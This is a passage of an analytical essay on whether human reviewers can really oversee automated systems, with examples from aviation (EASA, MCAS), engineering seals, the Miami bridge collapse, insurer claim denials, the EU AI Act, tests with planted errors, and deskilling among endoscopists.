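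The share of alerts that doctors override is a poor measure of whether the alerts work. A perfect doctor in this example would override 48 of the 50 alerts, or 96%, while one who dismissed everything would override 100% and miss both dangerous prescriptions. To tell the two apart, pharmacists have to judge whether each override in a sample was appropriate. They should also check some accepted alerts, because a doctor may change a good prescription just to get rid of a warning.

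Removing poor alerts can do more than asking doctors to pay attention. If the hospital switched off the 30 least useful alerts and kept both important ones, one alert in ten would matter instead of one in 25. Reading the remaining 20 carefully would take less than seven minutes. The hospital would have to check that removing the 30 was safe. Preferably, the software would record them silently for a while and a pharmacist would review the records.

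For a few errors, even a good alert gives too little protection. If a doctor orders ten times the highest safe dose of a dangerous drug, the software can hold the order until a pharmacist approves it. Requiring approval for every mild drug interaction would soon leave pharmacists as overloaded as the doctors, and patients would wait longer for drugs they need.

### What EASA's AI levels require of people

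European regulators are now writing rules for AI in aviation, including what its users must be able to do. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA classifies systems that use machine learning by the division of authority between system and user. The scheme draws on a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, which divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
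|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting incoming information |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user can check every decision | Full | Landing unless the pilot decides to go around |
| 2B | Takes some decisions by itself while the user can intervene in every action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
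| 3A | Runs by itself while the user can override it when safety requires | Limited, after an alert | A drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight |
| 3B | Runs without a user | None | |

These levels describe what users may do, not what they have time to do. MCAS used no machine learning, so the scheme wouldn't cover it, but it makes a useful comparison. Pilots had strong authority over MCAS, since they could counter every command it gave and switch off the electric trim altogether, but two crews still lost control.

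Level 3A depends even more on time, because the operator steps in after an alert. H has to cover both the delay before the alert and the operator's response. If one person supervises 20 drones and bad weather affects six of them at once, the operator may not get to the sixth alert until they have dealt with the other five. A test with one faulty drone would not reveal this problem, much as Boeing's simulator tests did not reveal the effect of several alerts.

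EASA does not rely on the levels alone. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the design handles alerts, overrides and training. These questions are more useful than the level for judging whether a pilot can prevent an accident.

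The same paper would exempt some AI tools from formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This makes sense when an engineer can really check the tool's answers. But it gives companies a reason to claim that a person verifies everything, so regulators would need evidence of how many errors that person catches.

EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal classifies systems by their authority and matches the requirements to each system's effect on safety. EASA would at first limit how critical a role AI systems can have, and would not let safety-related systems keep learning while in use. The article also quotes EASA's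 view that explanations and human-centred design should help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the rules could give AI too much authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It is right to worry about systems that nobody can inspect, since pilots can't quickly diagnose a system whose behaviour they don't understand. But keeping the final decision with a pilot protects passengers only if the pilot has time to make it. The limits on MCAS, by contrast, reduced the automation's authority without giving pilots another task.

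A second proposal is meant to apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA had not yet issued it or responded to comments on the first proposal. Looking further ahead, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper in June on Level 3 systems, whose users may be far away or absent.

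### When protection should move into the design

A designer should stop relying on the operator when slow but realistic responses take longer than H. A faster alert may be enough if the operator spends most of that time noticing the problem. It won't help much if the operator spends the time diagnosing the problem and the same fault sets off several other alarms. In that case, the designer should prevent the dangerous action, limit its size or make the machine put itself into a safe state.

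Automatic protection can cause accidents too. MCAS was an automatic function that Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling. It was dangerous because it relied on one sensor, could repeat its command and could move the stabilizer further than pilots could counter with the column. Automatic protection therefore needs reliable inputs and a limit on its own power, and somebody has to test what happens when it activates by mistake.

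Suppose that over ten million flights, a fault moves the stabilizer wrongly ten times, and three of the crews respond too slowly and crash. A monitor that always shut off the trim in time would prevent those three crashes. If it also shut off the trim by mistake 100 times, and each mistake had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a crash, it would add 0.1 expected crashes and clearly be worth having. If that chance were one in 20, it would add five, and the aircraft would be safer without it.

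Design changes can also give an expert enough time to be useful. In the head-scan example, surgery started after 80 minutes because the scan with the bleed the software missed waited 50 minutes in the queue. If the hospital guaranteed that a radiologist would open every emergency scan within 20 minutes, whatever the software found, surgery could start after 50 minutes, within the 60-minute limit, provided the radiologist found the bleed.

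## Involvement and authority when a professional signs for the work

A radiologist may sign a report drafted by software without ever having met anyone who built that software. US engineering law requires more involvement. An engineer who puts a seal on a bridge design must have directed the work, not just checked the finished drawings.

### What an engineer's seal means

US states license professional engineers, who mark their drawings and reports with a personal seal. The seal identifies who is responsible for the work. By applying it, the engineer also attests to having been in responsible charge, which a model law by NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, defines as the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The seal doesn't guarantee that the design is free of errors.

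According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer in responsible charge takes part "from conception to completion". The engineer doesn't have to make every decision, but must direct and have authority over the people who make the others. Reviewing drawings somebody else has prepared, without involvement in the design, does not count as responsible charge.

One good reason for this rule is that a finished drawing leaves out many of the decisions behind it. Suppose an engineer receives drawings for a footbridge. The designer chose beams for a crowd load of 3 kilonewtons per square metre, but the bridge leads to a stadium, where a dense crowd could reach 5 kilonewtons per square metre. The drawings show the size of the beams but not the assumed load. An engineer who was there when the designer chose the load could have asked about the stadium.

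The question is also easier to ask at that stage, when the answer changes one number in a calculation. Once the drawings are complete, the answer may mean new beams, new foundations and a delay, so a reviewer with doubts has a reason to keep quiet.

### When an AI tool does the drafting

In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), the society's ethics board applies the rule to an invented case. An environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired uses AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the design only a cursory review. The client then finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks safety features that local regulations require.

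The board considered the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the facts, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. For the design, the board found it unethical to seal the work without maintaining responsible charge over the AI tool and its output, though using AI was not unethical in itself. The board compared an AI tool to an engineering intern, and said the engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for a solution, then challenge and understand the output before accepting it.

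The case supports involvement "from conception to completion" less strongly than it first appears. For both documents, the engineer supplied the information and then reviewed what the AI produced. The main difference was how thorough the review was. The client found the design errors by reading the finished documents, so a careful review of the final output could have caught them too. An early wrong assumption, like the crowd load on the footbridge, would have tested the rule better.

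The board is also inconsistent about disclosure. In its discussion, it argues that AI shaped the documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed using it, but it concludes that the engineer had no obligation to do so unless the contract required it.

State boards can be more specific. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's licensing board tells engineers to control all the data that goes into an AI tool and to review work in progress as well as the final product. They must also keep records showing responsible charge and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

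The last requirement protects against the serious risk of an engineer signing for something he or she doesn't understand. Read strictly, though, it might rule out some safe uses. An AI tool might compare 10,000 layouts for a roof and find one that uses a fifth less steel. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, but a competent one could calculate whether the chosen roof will stand. A better requirement would be that the engineer can verify the result independently. The records also matter, because they can show whether the engineer actually did so.

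NCEES has not adopted an AI framework of its own. The "framework" in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) is a column by Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, in a newsletter that doesn't necessarily reflect the council's policies. Cornett offers four principles:

- AI is a tool, so both the choice of tool and its use matter.
- The technology is moving faster than the law.
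- Guardrails are part of the work.
- Administrative tasks such as scheduling are the safest place to start.

Cornett wants complaint investigators to ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under appropriate professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. These questions are sensible but don't define "appropriate." North Carolina's list would be more useful to an investigator, who can check whether the engineer has the records.

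The profession seems to agree that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI. For the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), researchers interviewed 21 people, including engineering executives, clients, insurers and licensing officials, and all of these groups held this view. The institute chose the participants for their experience, so the interviews don't measure opinion across the profession. They also can't show whether engineers who accept this responsibility catch the AI's errors.

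The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would extend the profession's standards to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI systems with a direct impact on public safety. Many machine-learning engineers, who usually need no licence, would be covered. NSPE represents licensed engineers and so has an interest in keeping licences valuable, but the proposal addresses a real gap. In radiology, often nobody signs for the threshold that decides which scans the software flags, even though a radiologist signs for each report.

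### The Florida bridge and its outside reviewer

Florida requires unusual bridges to have both a knowledgeable engineer in responsible charge within the design team and an independent check by a second engineer outside it. The collapse of a footbridge at Florida International University in Miami shows how both safeguards can fail.

On 15 March 2018, the unfinished bridge's 174-foot main span fell onto a road that was open to traffic, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. According to the NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the failure began at the north end, at the node (connection) where two members of the concrete truss met the deck. The design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had miscalculated both the load on this node and its strength.

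One of these errors shows what an independent check could have questioned. The diagonal member pushed sideways on the node, and two things kept the concrete from sliding: the steel bars crossing the joint and the force pressing its surfaces together. With the values FIGG chose, the formula in the US bridge design code reduces to

strength = A × f + P

where A is the area of the steel, f is the stress at which it yields and P is the pressing force. Engineers normally increase a bridge's weight by 25% in their calculations, to be on the safe side. In this formula, however, the weight contributes to P and makes the joint stronger, so increasing it is unsafe. FIGG increased it by 25% anyway. The Federal Highway Administration considered no increase at all to be the most anyone could justify, and recommended a 10% reduction.

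In a made-up joint, the steel contributes 300 units of strength, the weight presses with 1,000, and the diagonal pushes with 1,400. Leaving aside a further safety factor, FIGG's method increases the 1,000 to 1,250 and gives a strength of 1,550, which looks safe. Without the increase, the strength is 1,300 and the joint fails. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would miss this, because 300 and 1,250 do add up to 1,550.

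Florida's rules required the reviewing firm to verify the design independently, using different software and processes from the designer's. The firm also had to examine the bridge during the phases of construction, because a half-built bridge carries its weight differently from a finished one.

FIGG had planned to have another of its offices do the review. In June 2016, the Florida Department of Transportation told FIGG that it needed a separate firm, which FIGG hadn't budgeted for. The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000 for what it called a "very thorough scope", while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then accepted $61,000 and cut the time from ten weeks to seven, with no change to the agreed scope.

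Louis Berger built its own computer model, but only of the finished bridge as one structure. It did not analyse the construction stages or the nodes. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but the designer had not agreed to the budget and time. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract. Louis Berger still sealed letters certifying that its review met the state's requirements.

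The firm also lacked the required qualification. To qualify, a firm needed at least three engineers who each had five years' experience designing complex concrete bridges, and Florida had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013 for lack of such experience. Because of a technical error, the department's website listed the firm as qualified anyway. Louis Berger passed this listing on to FIGG, which never asked for the official letter, and the department didn't check its own records when the sealed certificates arrived.

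ENR's *NTSB Vice Chairman Slams Design-Construction Team for Miami Bridge Collapse* quotes the vice chairman as calling Louis Berger's budget explanation "disingenuous and unconscionable". That seems fair, because a firm that can't afford to do a review can decline to certify it. But Florida's manual also made the omission easier by not specifically requiring reviewers to check every node. The NTSB concluded that the collapse might not have happened if the manual had required this. The board recommended adding the requirement and making reviewers submit proof that they are qualified.

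Engineers had a second chance to catch the error when cracks appeared at the node and grew quickly. FIGG's engineer of record, who was responsible for the design, did not recognise how serious they were. FIGG decided to tighten the steel rods in the diagonal member again, probably to press the cracked joint together. The NTSB calculated that tightening the rods added about 1.6 times as much force pushing the joint sideways as force holding it together. Nobody outside the design-build team had reviewed the plan, and the bridge collapsed while workers were tightening the rods.

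The NTSB's investigation summary, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, also faults five organisations for failing to stop the work and close the road as necessary. They included the university, the builder and the state's transportation department. All five had people on the project, but none used their authority in time.

### Knowledge from inside, independence from outside

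FIGG's engineer of record was involved from early on and knew the design well, but that did not protect him from his own errors. People who check their own assumptions tend to find them reasonable, and they have a reputation to protect and a schedule to meet. An outside reviewer is less affected by these pressures but also knows less about the design. The reviewer may never hear about the stadium next to the footbridge unless someone passes on the reasoning behind the design.

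An involved engineer and an outside engineer can therefore catch more errors together than two involved or two outside engineers. Suppose a design has 100 errors, of which 50 are early wrong assumptions that leave little trace in the drawings and 50 come from methods the design team habitually gets wrong. If an involved engineer catches 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and an outside engineer does the reverse, each catches 50 errors.

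If their misses are independent within each kind, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of each kind and catch 84 errors. Two involved engineers would miss 4% of the wrong assumptions but 64% of the wrong methods, and would catch 66 errors. In practice, two colleagues probably share blind spots, so the second would add even less.

To get this benefit, the outsider has to stay independent while learning what the insider knows. The outside engineer could judge first, by choosing loads and methods from the client's requirements and calculating the result, and then read the design team's assumptions and investigate every difference. Somebody other than the designer should also choose the reviewer and set the fee. In Miami, the designer hired Louis Berger to review its work, so Louis Berger was competing for the approval of the firm it was meant to challenge.

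A hospital could divide the work on its head-scan software in the same way. A radiologist who helped choose the labels and the threshold knows which bleeds the software wasn't designed to find. A radiologist from another hospital could test it on scans that the development team didn't select. Both can find faults that no single scan reveals, but neither replaces the radiologist who reads each patient's scan.

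### Signing without looking

Louis Berger did part of the review it certified, but professionals can also sign after almost no review. In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, on how the health insurer Cigna rejected claims. A system called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When it found a mismatch, a company doctor signed off on the denial, often in a batch with others and without opening the patient's file.

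Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have required 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for both months, so Cigna evidently never planned for its doctors to read the files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool, not AI, that speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests and procedures. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The last point matters, but patients could still get a bill they didn't owe.

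The time per case doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If Cigna's list of accepted tests was accurate, most of the denials may have been right. But then the doctors' signatures added nothing, and Cigna could have told patients that a computer had rejected their claims. The signatures mainly made automatic decisions look like medical ones. Appeals wouldn't have revealed the error rate either, since Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

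Patients sued in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead without deciding whether the accusations were true. A California law, SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide, taking into account the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds, but the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would probably have to check an insurer's records to find out whether its doctors had read the files.

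### Who takes the blame

Cigna's doctors show how an organisation can use a person's signature to make a decision look legitimate. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can also be held morally and legally responsible, despite having had little power to prevent the failure. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

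The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But US accident investigators had also faulted Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

Operators may sometimes be at fault. The safety driver was reportedly watching a television show, and drivers who expect no consequences may pay even less attention. Holding such drivers responsible is compatible with Elish's argument, because she objects to blaming people for what they could not control. A court can blame a driver for watching television and also ask who designed a job that makes it so tempting.

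An engineer's seal and a radiologist's signature both concentrate responsibility on one person. An engineer in responsible charge has had control over the work and can refuse to seal it. A radiologist who must sign 200 draft reports a day, with no say over the software or the schedule, is responsible for the reports without having that control.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. He concludes that the policies do harm by making it acceptable for a government to use a faulty algorithm, since a person is supposedly there to correct it, and by letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility to frontline staff.

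Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review the proposal before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the people who oversee algorithms.

The first claim is too strong if it covers every kind of review. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people alone did better than AI alone, so some reviewers catch errors without spoiling too many correct answers. Removing a weak review could also make things worse if the agency keeps the algorithm. Green's proposal is also hard to carry out, because it's difficult to collect evidence about a review before anyone has done it. An agency could test its reviewers on past cases with known answers, but they may behave differently once the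 work becomes routine.

His second claim is more convincing. A hospital that says "a radiologist checks every report" may find it easier to buy software that misses too many bleeds, even if nobody has measured what the radiologist catches. Public approval suits government agencies better than private hospitals, but a hospital can still ask for the evidence. If the radiologist catches too few errors, the hospital shouldn't count the review as a reason to accept the software.

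### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between their providers and the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers. Article 14 mainly covers providers, who must design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. A provider of head-scan software, for example, might have to explain which kinds of bleed the software often misses and let the radiologist delete a draft.

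Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a warning on the screen could meet the wording without helping anyone catch an error. As Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Apart from some exceptions for police, migration and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that it isn't enough for one person to confirm the match and another to countersign. Separate confirmation gives the second check some independence, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

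Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, conclude that clinicians need to understand a system's limitations and potential for error before they can oversee it. They put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

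The two articles address much of what went wrong in the earlier cases. Cigna's doctors had competence and formal authority, but 1.2 seconds per case is hard to reconcile with "necessary support". The 737 MAX pilots lacked an explanation of the system they had to correct, and Article 14 would require such an explanation for a high-risk AI system. However, neither article requires the overseer to have helped design the system, as responsible charge would, or sets a minimum time per case or catch rate.

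McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that although the law requires a person with competence, training and authority, nobody says exactly how to provide these or who the person is. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both articles. These would be more useful if they recommended that deployers measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

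These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, the date that Dennstädt and colleagues still gave in June. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

| High-risk systems | Example | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
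| Products covered by certain EU safety laws, or their safety components | Head-scan software that needs an outside body's assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not change the wording of either article, but it weakened a separate duty to make staff competent with AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. For high-risk systems, Article 26 will still require trained and competent overseers.

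The Commission may also limit the provider's duties under Article 14 for products where other EU safety laws protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases. This power doesn't extend to Article 26, so a hospital would keep its own duties even if the maker of its software had fewer.

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to aircraft. However, EU aviation rules for AI safety components have to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. The aviation rules themselves will therefore have to define airlines' duties to their pilots.

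Older systems get the largest exemption. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, neither the provider nor the deployer has to meet the high-risk requirements unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. The only exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. If head-scan software first went on sale in 2027, a private hospital could buy it in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. The exemption also gives the provider a reason to put off any major redesign, including one that would make the software's errors easier for radiologists to see.

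## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and keep their skill

When an insurer's doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each claim, they obviously aren't reviewing the claims, but most weak reviews are harder to recognise. If a hospital's radiologists change only 1% of the software's drafts, the software may be excellent or the radiologists may be inattentive.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

With e, c and f as before for the machine's error rate, the catch rate and the false-override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change is

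override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

A hospital that knows only the override rate can't work out the other three. Suppose two hospitals each process 2,000 drafts, and their radiologists make no false overrides:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 25 | 100 |
| Drafts that radiologists correct | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong reports that go out | 5 | 80 |

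Reviewers may also notice an error and let it stand. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, justify not taking a biopsy and reassure the patient. Accepting the flag is easier, even if it leads to care the patient doesn't need.

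The hospitals could find out which of them has the problem by placing known faults, called seeded errors, among real cases. Hospital A's radiologists should catch about 40 of 50 seeded errors, and hospital B's about 10.

The hospitals could also have a second radiologist reread the scans for a random sample of accepted drafts, without seeing the draft or the first radiologist's decision. In a sample of 400 accepted drafts from each hospital, there would be about one error at hospital A and 16 at hospital B. Even if the second radiologist missed a fifth of them, the difference would be clear. This method uses the software's real errors, but it can't reveal those that both radiologists miss.

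A later scan or an operation may reveal some of the bleeds that everyone missed. But this follow-up takes time, and a small bleed that heals by itself may never be found. Doctors also order fewer follow-up scans for patients without a reported bleed, which makes missed bleeds less likely to be discovered.

### How to plant an error safely

A hospital should model its planted errors on mistakes the software has made, such as missing a bleed on a blurred scan or reporting a calcification as blood. If it plants only obvious errors, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch the software's real ones. It also needs a reliable correct answer for each case, for example from a surgeon who later saw the bleed. Some test cases should have correct drafts, so the hospital can also count how often reviewers wrongly override the software.

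The safest way to insert an error is to use an archived scan under an invented patient's name. A false draft on a current patient's scan would be more realistic, but if the radiologist missed it and the safeguards failed, that patient could get the wrong treatment. The invented patient needs a plausible age, referral and medical history, or radiologists will soon recognise the fakes. Radiologists should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when. The hospital should avoid planting them when the department is busy, because each fake scan delays the real ones behind it.

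A planted case has to be removed before anyone acts on it. The software can intercept the report when the radiologist signs it, before it reaches any patient record. But a radiologist who sees a large bleed may phone a surgeon before signing, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the radiologist marks the scan as urgent. Someone outside the reading room should keep a list of the planted cases and check every day that none are left in the system.

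The catch rate is the number of planted errors that radiologists corrected, divided by the number they reviewed. An edit counts only if it fixes the planted fault. Right after signing, the radiologist should see the scan with the fault marked, because radiologists often don't find out whether they were right. If the hospital punishes misses, radiologists will have a reason to warn each other about the planted errors.

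### False bombs in airport baggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so an airport can't judge them by how many they find. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain that many airports instead measure detection with threat image projection (TIP). The software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a threat, such as a bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener can then check the bag's real contents. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss, which poses no danger because the threat isn't real.

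The UK regulates the use of threat image projection (TIP) for cabin baggage. The defence company QinetiQ has supported the programme for over 20 years and manages the images. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists greater motivation, vigilance and familiarity with threats among the benefits. QinetiQ is a supplier, but its claims are plausible because TIP shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

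TIP may have only a limited effect on vigilance, however. If an airport projects a threat into one bag in a hundred, targets are still rare, and volunteers often missed rare targets in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Real bombs are also too rare for an airport to measure whether screeners get better at finding them. TIP is therefore more convincing as a way to measure how well screeners detect threats than as a way to improve their detection.

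*Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends pooling data to get a large enough sample, using a large, representative library of threats, and allowing for the difficulty of each image. A screener who gets a knife seen edge-on behind a laptop will score lower than an equally good colleague who gets a pistol seen from the side.

Some projected threats also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could make TIP less effective. They studied such flaws in a simulated task with security officers. A screener who learns to recognise pasted-in images could get a high score and still miss a real bomb. A hospital would have the same problem if its planted drafts used phrases that the real software never uses.

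### What 12 out of 20 can show

Suppose radiologists catch 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but chance could easily have made the result higher or lower. A common 95% interval, the Wilson interval, includes every true catch rate c that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate:

|0.6 − c| ≤ 1.96 × √(c(1 − c) / 20)

Solving this for c gives a range from about 39% to 78%. For a reviewer who spoils 2% of correct outputs, the break-even error rate is between 2.5% and 4.9%. If the software is wrong on 3.5% of scans, the hospital doesn't know whether the review reduces errors or adds to them.

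The hospital can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If the radiologists corrected 30 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 50 (30 / 0.6), of which they missed about 20. The ends of the interval give a range of 8 to 47 missed errors. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones; if real errors are harder to catch, the radiologists missed more.

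If reviewers catch 120 out of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. But a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, one in a hundred with a planted error, would need 400 working days to see 200 of them. Ten radiologists could do it in 40 days, but the hospital would learn little about each member of the group, because a colleague who catches 90% can offset one who catches 30% in the average. Even a radiologist who catches 20 out of 20 might have a true catch rate of only 84%, so a perfect score is weak evidence that nothing fatal will get through.

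### Cheaper signals and how people can game them

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes a table of conditions for effective human review, with an indicator for each. The indicator for vigilance combines reviewers' catch rate on seeded faults over time with a comparison between their override rate and the machine's measured error rate. That comparison would reveal the problem at hospital B, where radiologists change 1% of drafts but the software gets 5% wrong. The hospital can make the comparison only if it has measured the software's error rate, for example through blind second review.

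Other indicators in the table include review time compared with the time available, and how long it takes to halt the system in a drill. The drill is valuable because a reviewer can catch every planted error and still not know how to switch the software off. Ghanem proposes these indicators but hasn't tested them.

Hospitals can collect some signals from their ordinary records, but each has a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one:

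| Signal | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides | Reviewers have stopped checking | The software has improved | Make trivial edits |
| Shorter reviews | Reviewers are skimming | Practice has made them faster | Leave the file open |
| More changes from right to wrong | Reviewers trust the software too much | The cases have become harder | Record a vague first opinion |
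| Fewer escalations | Reviewers no longer notice doubtful cases | Fewer doubtful cases arrive | Escalate some easy cases |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking at review time alongside other data. Reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same are a warning sign, as are reviews that take no longer for complex work than for simple work. But a long review isn't necessarily a good one. In the Nottingham mammography experiment, readers with the AI tool looked at the images almost as intently as before and still found far fewer of the cancers the tool had missed.

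A low number of escalations can also mean that reviewers don't know whom to call. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a study that developed a checklist for the UK's National Health Service, found that unclear escalation routes for disagreements between clinicians and AI were a recurring problem.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. If a hospital gives bonuses for longer reviews, radiologists can earn them by leaving scans open without looking at them. The people who run the tests should therefore be separate from those who decide on pay.

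### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Attentive reviewers may still get worse at the underlying work because the machine does more of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) searches the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. A standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

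*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. After the introduction, doctors used the software for some patients but not others. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

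Because this was a before-and-after comparison, the patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that it isn't clear whether chance alone decided which later patients had a colonoscopy without AI. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The patients' sex doesn't explain the drop, since the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The drop also remained after statistical adjustment, but the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

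Another figure suggests a change in the patients. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the same study found a detection rate of 25.3% with AI, which is lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. If the software helps at all, either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find or the doctors had become worse at searching in general. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so any loss of skill probably affected less dangerous growths.

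Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
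| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from the rate before. Mori was also an author of the Polish study, so the two results don't come from rival research groups.

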